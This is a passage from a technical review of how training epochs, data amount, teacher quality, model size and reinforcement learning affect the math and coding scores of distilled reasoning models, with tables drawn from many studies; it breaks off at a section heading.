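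The one-epoch student saw as many examples of how to stop as the others did, because every trace has an ending and each student in the experiment saw 51,200 of them. Liu's team, which found that scores kept rising until the fifth or sixth epoch, suspected "exposure bias". During training a model always continues its teacher's text, but when it answers a question it continues its own, so small departures can accumulate. A student that has learned its traces very well might drift less. Kopiczko's team doesn't claim to have found the cause.

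Ren and colleagues saw a related pattern when they tested a student model repeatedly during training. Its answers first became much longer and often followed unproductive lines of reasoning. With more training, they became shorter and more accurate. Unfinished answers may therefore be an ordinary sign that a student needs more training.

### Does more data stop helping?

Kopiczko's team also had two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, write solutions to the same math problems, and trained Olmo on each model's solutions. In the table, the larger budget always has four times as many examples as the smaller one, for the same number of epochs.

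| Epochs | 0.6B teacher, 6,400 updates | 0.6B teacher, 25,600 updates | 8B teacher, 6,400 updates | 8B teacher, 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 25.4 | 33.3 |
| 16 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.1 | 35.5 |
| 32 | 21.6 | 20.2 | 24.5 | 30.1 |

With the small teacher, four times as much data didn't help. The best average accuracy went from 21.6 to 20.8, which is probably noise, and the best pass@n score fell from 54.0 to 49.5. With the larger teacher, the same increase raised the best average accuracy from 26.1 to 35.5 and the best pass@n score from 55.0 to 66.6. The accuracy gain is 4.7 points per doubling, as steep as many curves cited as evidence for data scaling. The student was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the flat result with the small teacher.

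The study's title is therefore easy to read too broadly. The study shows that many epochs on a small set beat one epoch on a large set when the number of updates is fixed and small. Most published curves don't fix the number of updates. The OpenThoughts team used at least five epochs at every size, Wu's team used eight, and Liu's team trained until the scores leveled off. In those experiments, larger sets also get more updates, so students can train on new problems without giving up repetition.

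The training budgets also differ widely. Kopiczko's student models processed at most 51,200 examples, counting repeats. Five epochs over Liu's largest set come to 11 million examples, more than 200 times as many. Training on all 51,200 of Kopiczko's examples for 16 epochs would take about 820,000 updates, longer than any run in the repetition study.

Ren's team came closer to separating the three quantities by changing the batch size. All three of their students had about 640 updates:

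| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |

Repetition helps, as the difference of almost 14 points on AIME between the first two rows confirms. From the second row to the third, the data grew eightfold while the numbers of epochs and updates stayed the same, so the third student processed eight times as many examples in total. All three scores rose by 3 or 4 points, or a little over one point per doubling of the data. The AIME gain alone could be noise, but together the gains show that new examples still added something. In another test, doubling the epochs to 16 on the 20,000 examples did not hurt most benchmark scores as long as the learning rate declined during training.

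*X-Coder* shows that training for too few epochs can hide the benefit of more tasks. The same 200,000 tasks gave a LiveCodeBench score of 42.9 after three epochs and 60.3 after eight. In the scaling experiment, only 32,000 tasks gave 43.7 after eight epochs. Comparing that result with the three-epoch score for 200,000 tasks would suggest that six times as many tasks added nothing. With short solutions, the extra five epochs added 8 points instead of 17, so students seem to need more repetition for long traces.

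The opposite mistake is to credit new data with the effect of extra updates. Yu's team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on 512 correct solutions, then repeated the experiment with 2,560 incorrect solutions added. The average math score rose from 20.4 to 26.4, which the team interprets as evidence that models can learn useful habits from wrong solutions. But the second model also received six times as many updates, and the team didn't test whether the first would have caught up if given the same number.

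### A hidden cost of repetition

Developers often train a reasoning model again for another purpose, and repeating data in the earlier training can make its skills less likely to survive. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) trained three versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to math problems, with 140 updates each. Each version then went through one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning with no math. The scores are for problems from MATH500.

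| Math training | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution at each visit | 94.6 | 95.0 |

The first and third versions saw the same problems equally often, so repeating the exact text must have caused the damage. A harsher second stage lowered the first version to 59.3, but five updates of further math training recovered nearly all of the loss. Mixing a little of the original data into a gentler second stage prevented any loss. Sheikh trained only a small set of added weights, so the effect might be different with full fine-tuning.

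With several answers per problem, a student model can revisit a problem many times without seeing the same text twice. This is a practical reason to use them, even if they do no better at first than repeating the same data.

The Qwen model already solved about 95 percent of these problems, so training could barely improve its score. Sheikh also tested a skill the model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 with a limited number of tokens. The version trained on repeated solutions scored 37.9 percent on new problems, while the version that saw each solution once scored 66.3 percent. Kopiczko's team similarly suggests that repetition may bring out abilities from pretraining instead of teaching new ones. If so, repetition would be enough for problems that a student model can nearly solve, but problems that require an unfamiliar method would need new examples. One artificial task is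 weak evidence for this, but the idea also fits the results on AIME questions that R1 itself could rarely solve, where the usual kind of data didn't help.

### When more data lowers the score

Some data make a student model worse from the start. When Ren's team trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on NuminaMath solutions, its MATH500 score fell from 77.8 to 74.8 and its LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 20.4. They attribute the drops to low-quality solutions. Training on long, verified reasoning traces raised both scores.

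In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a case in which adding more data erased a model's gains. They had DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, already distilled from R1, attempt 3,000 difficult math problems eight times each, then trained it for five epochs on growing numbers of its own correct solutions. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 35.3 with 8,000 solutions to 30.0 with 10,000, the same as before this training. They call this "scaling collapse" and attribute it to the lack of examples in which a model recovers from a mistake.

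To remedy this, they cut failed attempts off halfway and had the model continue until it reached the right answer. The student scored 43.3 after training on 10,000 of these corrected attempts, but that set included a second round of corrections, made from attempts that had failed again. Without the second round, the score fell from 40.0 with 8,000 examples to 33.3 with 10,000. A lack of recovery examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, because these sets consist entirely of recovery examples.

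Noise could explain both drops. The paper describes 32 attempts per question, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.3 points, counting only variation between attempts and not between training runs. A drop of 5.3 points would then be nearly three times the standard error of the difference between two scores. However, 32 attempts at 30 questions should produce scores in steps of about 0.1 points, and only about one score in 32 should equal a whole number of correct answers out of 30. Seven of the 14 AIME 2025 scores in the paper's text and tables do, including the 30.0 and the 33.3. Some of them may come from a single attempt per question, for which the standard error is about 7.5 points.

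Scores also depend on how the model is evaluated. Liu's team tested the same DeepSeek model before any further training and got 39.0 on AIME 2025, nine points more than Chen and colleagues did.

The other benchmarks look more like a plateau than a collapse:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.0 | 49.1 | 34.4 |
| 6,000 of its own solutions | 54.3 | 49.7 | 35.0 |
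| 10,000 of its own solutions | 52.2 | 48.5 | 34.9 |

None of these scores rose or fell by much more than two points. We would expect a flat curve here, because the problems stayed the same and a model produces more correct solutions to problems it already solves often than to those it usually fails. It could therefore learn little from most of the added examples.

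## Do hard problems need a larger model rather than more data?

The claim that hard problems need a larger model has two parts. The first is that a model of a given size stops gaining accuracy on hard tasks however much data it trains on. The second is that a larger model trained the same way gets past that limit. Each part needs its own evidence. A model's accuracy can level off because of the teacher or the mix of problems, and then a larger model would level off too. A larger model can also score higher on the same data while the smaller one is still improving.

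An ideal test would be to train several sizes of one model family on several amounts of the same data, with the same teacher and settings, and score the hard questions separately. Each published experiment covers only part of this design.

### An 8-billion-parameter student and its 70-billion-parameter teacher

Zhu and colleagues arrived at one version of the claim when they gave their SynthQuestions student, an 8-billion-parameter model, preference training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote five answers to each of 100,000 requests, and a reward model picked the best and worst answer to each. The student then learned to prefer the best answer to the worst. The team repeated this with requests from three other datasets.

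| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Student, MAmmoTH2 requests | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| Student, GenQA requests | 28.5 | 17.4 |
| Student, OpenHermes requests | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| Student, SynthQuestions requests | 33.8 | 24.8 |
| Meta's own 8B chat model | 22.6 | 20.6 |
| Meta's own 70B chat model (the teacher) | 33.2 | 44.5 |

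The best student matched its teacher on AlpacaEval but scored almost 20 points lower on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may still require a larger model.

The student's tie with its teacher on AlpacaEval is doubtful, because the raw win rate rewards long answers. Preference training raised that rate by at least nine points with every set of requests, even MAmmoTH2's, which didn't change the Arena-Hard score. The student may have mainly learned a style that the judge scores highly. If so, it could be well behind its teacher on everyday requests too, and the gap on Arena-Hard would not need a separate explanation.

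The teacher and student also differ in more than size, because Meta fine-tuned the teacher on different data with different methods. Comparing Meta's own two models is fairer. The larger one leads by 11 points on AlpacaEval and 24 on Arena-Hard, which suggests that size, or what a larger model learns in pretraining, matters more on harder requests.

However, this experiment doesn't show that 24.8 is a ceiling. Zhu's team used only one amount of preference data, and changing the requests alone moved the Arena-Hard score by nine points. The same base model later reached 35.3 after SFT on the 1.46 million examples of Infinity Instruct Subject, closing more than half the gap to the 70-billion-parameter model.

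### The base model can outweigh both size and data

Zhu and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on SynthQuestions, which allows a rough comparison of size, data and pretraining:

| Base model | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1 million | 70.5 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 | 79.9 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100,000 | 87.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 77.2 |

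On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.5 points higher than LLaMA-3-8B with slightly fewer parameters and a tenth as many training examples. Doubling Qwen's size added only 3.7 points. Differences in pretraining most likely explain the 18.5-point gap, although some of Qwen's pretraining text may also have resembled the test.

Model size mattered less on the harder of two math tests, whereas we would expect it to matter more if hard problems needed a larger model. The 14-billion-parameter model made 38 percent fewer errors than the smaller one on GSM8K but only 6 percent fewer on MATH, the harder test. The training set also mattered more than size. With 100,000 examples from GenQA, OpenHermes or MAmmoTH2, the 14-billion-parameter model scored between 36.8 and 40.5 on MATH, below the 7-billion-parameter model trained on SynthQuestions.

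The differences between generations of models are even larger on AIME 2024. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 5 million of OpenMathInstruct-2's short solutions solved 4 of the 30 questions. *MathSmith* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 20 before any further training, and OpenThinker3-7B averages 69 percent. These models differ in almost everything, including whether they write long reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that size alone doesn't determine the hardest problem a model can solve.

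### Small models and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, held more conditions constant. They collected two solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, a short one from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a long trace from QwQ-32B-Preview. They kept the problems that both teachers solved and trained ten student models on one kind of solution or the other. The averages below cover five math benchmarks.

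| Student | Average, short | Average, long | AIME 2024, short | AIME 2024, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
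| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while those with 7 billion or more did better when trained on long reasoning traces. Li and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap".

The AIME results suggest that size and data work together. When trained on short solutions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen solved three questions, the same number as a model a tenth of its size. When trained on long traces, it solved twelve and the smaller model solved one. The larger model was therefore no better on the hardest test until it was trained on long traces. The size of the effect is uncertain because each student had only one attempt at 30 questions, and training the two largest students updated only a small set of added weights. The student that gained most was also the one most like its teacher,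 another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The small students may have struggled for reasons other than limited capacity. The gap was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in math, so Li and colleagues suspect that ordinary small models know too little mathematics to follow the traces. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on one long trace for every four short solutions also raised its average to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Two epochs over a few thousand problems is also very little training for long traces, and one student the researchers examined repeated itself and never stopped, as undertrained students in other experiments have done.

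In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to the ideal grid for SFT. They trained nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's math traces, and averaged accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH500. Their settings work out to 3,000 to 4,000 updates for every set, so longer training alone doesn't explain the better results from larger sets.

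With 8,000 examples, accuracy fell in every model family. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 50 to 45 percent, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model dropped from 24 to about 6 percent. Scores rose again with more data, and larger models needed less of it to recover. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting accuracy with 16,000 examples, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its own. Two models never regained their starting accuracy. With all 220,000 examples, Gemma reached only 15 percent, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was at 11 percent, down from 14.

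Both models were still recovering, so they had not reached a ceiling. Gemma gained about nine points as the data grew 27-fold. At the same rate, it would need another 27-fold increase, to about 6 million examples, just to return to its original score. Reinforcement learning after SFT also took the small Qwen model past its starting point.

Luo and colleagues attribute the early drop to the length of the answers. After 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which Qwen reconsidered a step jumped from under 5 percent to about 75 percent, and each extra step is another chance to make an error. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated a long sum as 11,440 before fine-tuning. After 8,000 examples, it calculated 11,250 + 59 as 11,299, repeated the error in its checks for more than 5,000 tokens, and answered 11,430. After 64,000 examples, it still checked its work at length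 but got the sum right. The model seems to pick up the habit of checking from the first few thousand examples, before it can check reliably.

The training settings may have made the drop larger. Luo's team used the same learning rate throughout but raised the batch size from 8 to 128 as the data grew, so updates on the smallest set were much noisier.

### Can small models learn from hard problems?

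Hard problems pose a different difficulty from long traces. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on MATH problems, with and without the two hardest levels. Adding those levels lowered accuracy from 21.5 to 18.7 percent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.4 to 36.6 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47 percent either way. Even on Level 5 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse when its training included problems from that level, solving 12.5 percent rather than 14.9 percent.

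Yadav and colleagues call this a "capacity boundary". To check whether the gain came simply from using a smaller training set, they also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on an equally small random sample from all five levels, and it did worse than with the full set. That supports their view that this model learned more from easier problems. It also means that more data still helped when the problems came from all five levels, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

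The result may not carry over to SFT. Their method compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones, so a small model that fails every time has no correct solution to learn from, whereas a teacher's trace would supply one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this distinction about DeepSeek's small models, where a 7-billion-parameter model learned more math from R1's traces than a similar model learned by reinforcement learning. This suggests that small models have more trouble finding good reasoning than imitating it. Yadav and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and note that millions of synthetic examples might have a different effect.

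*MathSmith* tests supervised fine-tuning on synthetic problems. To create each problem, Zhan and colleagues drew five concepts at random from about 11,000 on PlanetMath and had a Qwen3-8B model combine them into a question. They trained this problem writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when a 30-billion-parameter teacher produced a longer reasoning trace and when most of the teacher's repeated answers agreed. They then trained several sizes of Qwen3 on 50,000 of these problems and tested them on OlympiadBench.

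The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models did slightly worse with this data, and larger ones did better. The small models seem to have done worse than the same models trained on easier datasets, not worse than before training. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, but they tried only 50,000 problems on the small models. That may be too few for a small model to learn from problems this hard, since experiments described earlier found that the best difficulty rises with the number of examples. For Qwen3-8B, MathSmith's lead over two other datasets widened as the number of problems grew from 50,000 to 200,000.

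*AgentArk* (2026) reports a less hopeful result for an even smaller student, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on traces from several cooperating copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With more traces, the student often stopped improving or got worse, especially on GSM8K and a medical test. Selecting traces by the quality of their individual steps gave steadier results, so the team concluded that trace quality limited this student more than quantity did.

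For models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, it is a fair practical guide that hard problems need a larger model rather than more data. Adding hard problems or long traces in the usual amounts may not help these models or may even harm them, and a larger model avoids the trouble. It is much less certain that small models have a true limit, because DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on about 800,000 traces, improved even on problems it had never solved.

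### A ceiling or a slower climb?

A small model might fall behind because it learns less from each example, without ever reaching a limit. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied size and data together for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, and fitted the share of held-out problems that each model failed, *L*, as

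$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here *D* is the amount of data, *N* is the number of parameters, and *E* depends only on *N*. The exponent *k* sets how fast the failures shrink. It grows with *N* toward a maximum, *K*max, and reaches half of that at *N* = *N*₀. In the fits, *k* grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

This power law has no ceiling at any size, but a small *k* can amount to one in practice. Suppose *k* is 0.10 for a large model and 0.05 for a small one (invented values). To halve its failures, the large model needs about a thousand times more data and the small one about a million times more. No developer would collect that much, so the small model's curve would look nearly flat over any practical range of data.

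A limit could still exist beyond the range tested. The team also sorted the problems from easy to hard, so difficulty rises along with the amount of data. *D* includes repeated problems, which worked nearly as well as new ones for up to 25 passes, so the curves partly reflect longer training.

Pretraining also mattered here. With the same recipe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at about 50 percent on the held-out problems, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at about 59 percent.

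In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied both student and teacher size and kept the problems fixed. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and training shifts each token's probability toward the teacher's. The team paired five sizes of Qwen2.5 student with five sizes of teacher, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH problems.

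Student size mattered far more than teacher size. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7 percent with the smallest teacher and 87.3 percent with the largest. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored at most 40.8 percent, and did slightly worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher (37.7 percent) than with a 3-billion-parameter one. According to the fitted law, doubling the student's size while keeping the same teacher removes about 19 percent of the student's remaining errors.

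Every student larger than its teacher ended up outscoring it. The law fit less well when it included an error from the teacher that no student could remove. A weak teacher therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on a stronger student, at least when the student practices on its own solutions.

Neither grid isolates the effect of model size, because larger models usually also get more computation in pretraining and end up knowing more. Bao and colleagues warn that parameter count is a proxy for all of these differences. They also didn't vary the amount of data, so their results can't show whether the 0.5-billion-parameter student would have kept improving with more problems. SynthLLM's 1-billion-parameter student, which had the smallest exponent of the three sizes, was still improving on MATH at 7.4 million examples.

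### Knowledge may need parameters more than reasoning does

A question can be hard because it takes many steps or because it requires an obscure fact. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that pretraining affects the two differently. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so on a fixed compute budget a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. The team trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine compute budgets and looked for the best size for each skill.

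Roberts and colleagues found that knowledge questions called for more parameters and less text than the usual balance between the two, while code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning, called for fewer parameters and more text. The difference depended partly on the mix of pretraining data, since a larger share of code raised the best model size for code. But when each skill had the same share of the data, knowledge still needed the larger model. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

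If hard problems are mostly a matter of reasoning, this is nearly the opposite of the claim. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment concerned pretraining and measured the probability a model gave the correct answer, not whether the model could solve a long problem by itself.

For science questions, the claim looks more plausible. A GPQA question may depend on a fact that a small model never stored, and practice at reasoning won't supply it. Doubling Qwen's size in the SynthQuestions experiment added about seven points on MMLU and six on GPQA, compared with less than four on MATH. (GSM8K doesn't fit this pattern, since it requires little knowledge and gained almost eight points.)

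Competition math may require stored knowledge too. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two reasons small models fail on AIME and HMMT problems. They may be bad at detecting when a line of reasoning has gone wrong, or they may lack information that further thinking can't recover. More reasoning traces could help with the first problem. The second would require a larger model, more pretraining or a way to look things up.

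*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) concluded that size limited how much a model cut to half its teacher's size could recover. The smaller model scored 40.3 on MMLU before any further training. But removing half of a trained model's weights causes damage that a model built at that size wouldn't have. Some of the curves also flattened because the training method updated few weights.

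### From 7 billion parameters upward

The best evidence against a fixed ceiling at 7 billion parameters comes from two experiments with the same model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 13.3 percent of AIME 2024 after Li and colleagues trained it on long traces for at most 7,500 problems. It solved 69.0 percent after training on the 1.2 million examples of OpenThoughts3. The 32-billion-parameter student in the first experiment solved only 40.0 percent. The two experiments used different problems and teachers, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the amount of data, but it didn't require a larger model.

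Larger models have an advantage in this range. Trained on the same few thousand traces, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved three times as many AIME questions as the 7-billion-parameter one. Developers can often make up the difference without using a larger model. For Xwin-Math, using ten times the parameters helped as much as doubling the data a little more than twice. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter *Nemotron-Cascade* student scored 72.8 on AIME 2025 after SFT, about the same as the best of the 32-billion-parameter students that Tian's team had trained earlier in the year.

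Models of nearly equal size can also respond differently to the same data. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B on between 16,500 and 88,900 examples. Both models' average scores on five benchmarks kept rising, but at different rates, which the team links to how capable each model was at the start. By the end, the gains had shrunk to 0.3 or 0.4 points. Flattening like this is weak evidence about the effect of model size, especially with one training run per point.

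Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, a larger model usually starts with a higher score and learns faster, but no experiment has shown a limit on hard math scores that more or better data couldn't raise. The AIME questions that models trained on R1's outputs never solved come closest, but R1 itself could rarely solve them.

There is little evidence from SFT above 32 billion parameters, and it doesn't favor size by itself. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower on AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size. OpenMathInstruct-2's 70-billion-parameter student solved only one more AIME question than the 8-billion-parameter student, though the larger student trained on about a third as much data. Tan and colleagues found that the benefit of size in reinforcement learning levels off in the same range.

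Large and small models alike fail at some hard problems. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. A simple program can check an answer, but finding one requires a search through many possible assignments. After training on worked searches, models with 3, 4 and 20 billion parameters all solved fewer than 4 percent, and the sevenfold increase in size made no visible difference. Much larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, solved at most 5 percent when given examples in the prompt. The author couldn't afford to fine-tune a model of that size, which might still work.

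## Can a model of the same size get past the plateau by other means?

Training a model with another method after its score has leveled off under SFT can rule out size as the cause of the plateau, without training a larger model. If the score improves, the model's size wasn't holding it back. A lack of improvement would be much weaker evidence that size is the cause, since the second method could simply be a poor one. A model that does improve may still reach a limit set by its size at a higher score.

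### AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 before and after RL

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on AceReason-Nemotron 1.1. After SFT on R1's traces, their 7-billion-parameter model had stopped gaining from further epochs, and they switched to RL. For each problem, the model writes 8 or 16 solutions, and a checker gives each one a reward *S* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each solution then gets an "advantage":

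$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Training makes a solution's tokens more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of about –0.6.

The table compares the model with its teacher, R1, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters. R1's scores come from *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the project's first version.

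| Benchmark | After SFT | After RL | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 31.1 | 42.9 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

RL closed three quarters of the gap to R1 on AIME 2025 and all of it on HMMT, so a 7-billion-parameter model could score higher than 48.4. It's less clear that RL got past a true plateau, because the SFT scores had flattened only as the number of epochs increased. The last time the dataset was enlarged, the AIME 2025 score still rose by 8 points.

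RL can also produce misleading plateaus. Liu's team began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, which lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. When they raised the limit to 16,000, the score climbed to 56.7. A model that skipped the 8,000-token stage leveled off at 51.8. The team guesses that R1's traces are too long and complex for a small model to reproduce, and that the tight limit forces it to reason more compactly.

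RL also made the amount of SFT data matter less. Two versions of the model trained on different amounts of SFT data were 6.6 points apart on AIME 2024 before RL and 1.6 points apart after it. This effect has limits, since a model that started RL from DeepSeek's weaker 7-billion-parameter student stayed well behind the best version on AIME 2025.

### RL against a larger model

Chen's team applied RL to DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, so their results can be compared with those of larger students trained on the same traces. The OpenMath-Nemotron models, also from NVIDIA, were trained only with SFT on math.

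| Model | Parameters | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's students | 14 billion | SFT | 69.7 | 50.2 |
| | 32 billion | SFT | 72.6 | 54.9 |
| | 70 billion | SFT | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | SFT, then RL | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron | 7 billion | SFT | 74.8 | 61.2 |
| | 14 billion | SFT | 76.3 | 63.0 |
| | 32 billion | SFT | 76.5 | 62.5 |

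On AIME 2025, RL added 17 points to the 14-billion-parameter model, while more than doubling the number of parameters added less than 5. Size made even less difference to the OpenMath models, which scored about the same with 7 billion parameters as with 32 billion.

But at 7 billion parameters, different SFT data improved results more than RL did. Chen's model of that size scored 53.6 on AIME 2025 after RL, well below the OpenMath model of the same size. Chen and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the size of the model and the subject.

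### Why practice can work where imitation stalls

SFT trains a model only on its teacher's text, so the model never learns which of its own habits lead to wrong answers. In RL, the model trains on its own attempts and learns to avoid the errors it makes.

A checker also needs only the final answer to a problem, not a worked solution, so in principle a model can practice on problems that no available teacher can solve. The AceReason models, however, improved a great deal by practicing on problems their teacher could solve. Chen's team discarded every math problem that R1 couldn't solve by majority vote, and Liu's team reused the same problems.

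The choice of problems can also change as the model improves. Late in training, Chen's team dropped every problem that their 7-billion-parameter model solved in more than six of 16 attempts. Training on the remaining 2,200 raised its AIME 2024 score from 62.2 to 65.9, while training on all 49,000 raised it to only 63.3. Most of a fixed set of examples eventually becomes too easy to teach the student much.

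### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Many researchers think RL mostly makes a model reliable at problems that it could already solve in some attempts. The evidence comes from pass@n with a large n. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained two Qwen3 base models with RL, without SFT first, and tested them on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Attempts | 4B before RL | 4B after RL | 8B before RL | 8B after RL |
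|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

RL nearly doubled the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model solved just as many problems. RL also changed the model's behavior surprisingly little. Zhang's team had the original 4-billion-parameter model write the answers, but used the RL model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4 percent of the total, recovered 90 percent of the gain. Just starting every answer with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35 percent.

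*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further, stating that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. In its experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3. On a 30-question test, the drop in pass@64 would equal one question.

AIME is a poor benchmark for this purpose because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Models don't guess that blindly, but the original model in Zhang's experiment gave more distinct answers than the RL model (9.4 against 8.0 in 16 attempts), so it had more chances to be right by luck. Liu's team found the same narrowing on AIME 2025, where the lead from RL fell from 8.3 points with 8 attempts to 1.2 with 128, which they attribute to the limited range of answers.

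Luck helps much less in writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the lead lasts on these problems. Liu's model still led by 5 points with 128 attempts on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, and Chen's 7-billion-parameter model led by about 10 points with 1,024 attempts. Chen's team also counted the problems that this model solved after RL but had failed 64 times before, and found 30 and 23 on two versions of LiveCodeBench and three on AIME 2024. Liu's team, starting from a stronger student and allowing 128 attempts, found more than ten on each version of LiveCodeBench. Some of these problems may already have been solvable before RL, since a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row about half the time.

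The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves a model at sub-tasks it can already do, which lets it build solutions it couldn't build before. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so 256 attempts will usually all fail. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about a third of the time. One could describe this improvement as greater reliability or as a new ability.

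Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found signs of both when they tracked pass@1024 during RL. Pass@1024 rose and then flattened, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They call the two phases "discovery" and "sharpening".

This dispute matters to the claim about model size when a model never solves a problem. If the model could already solve a problem in some attempts, its size wasn't what kept its average accuracy down.

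### When every attempt fails

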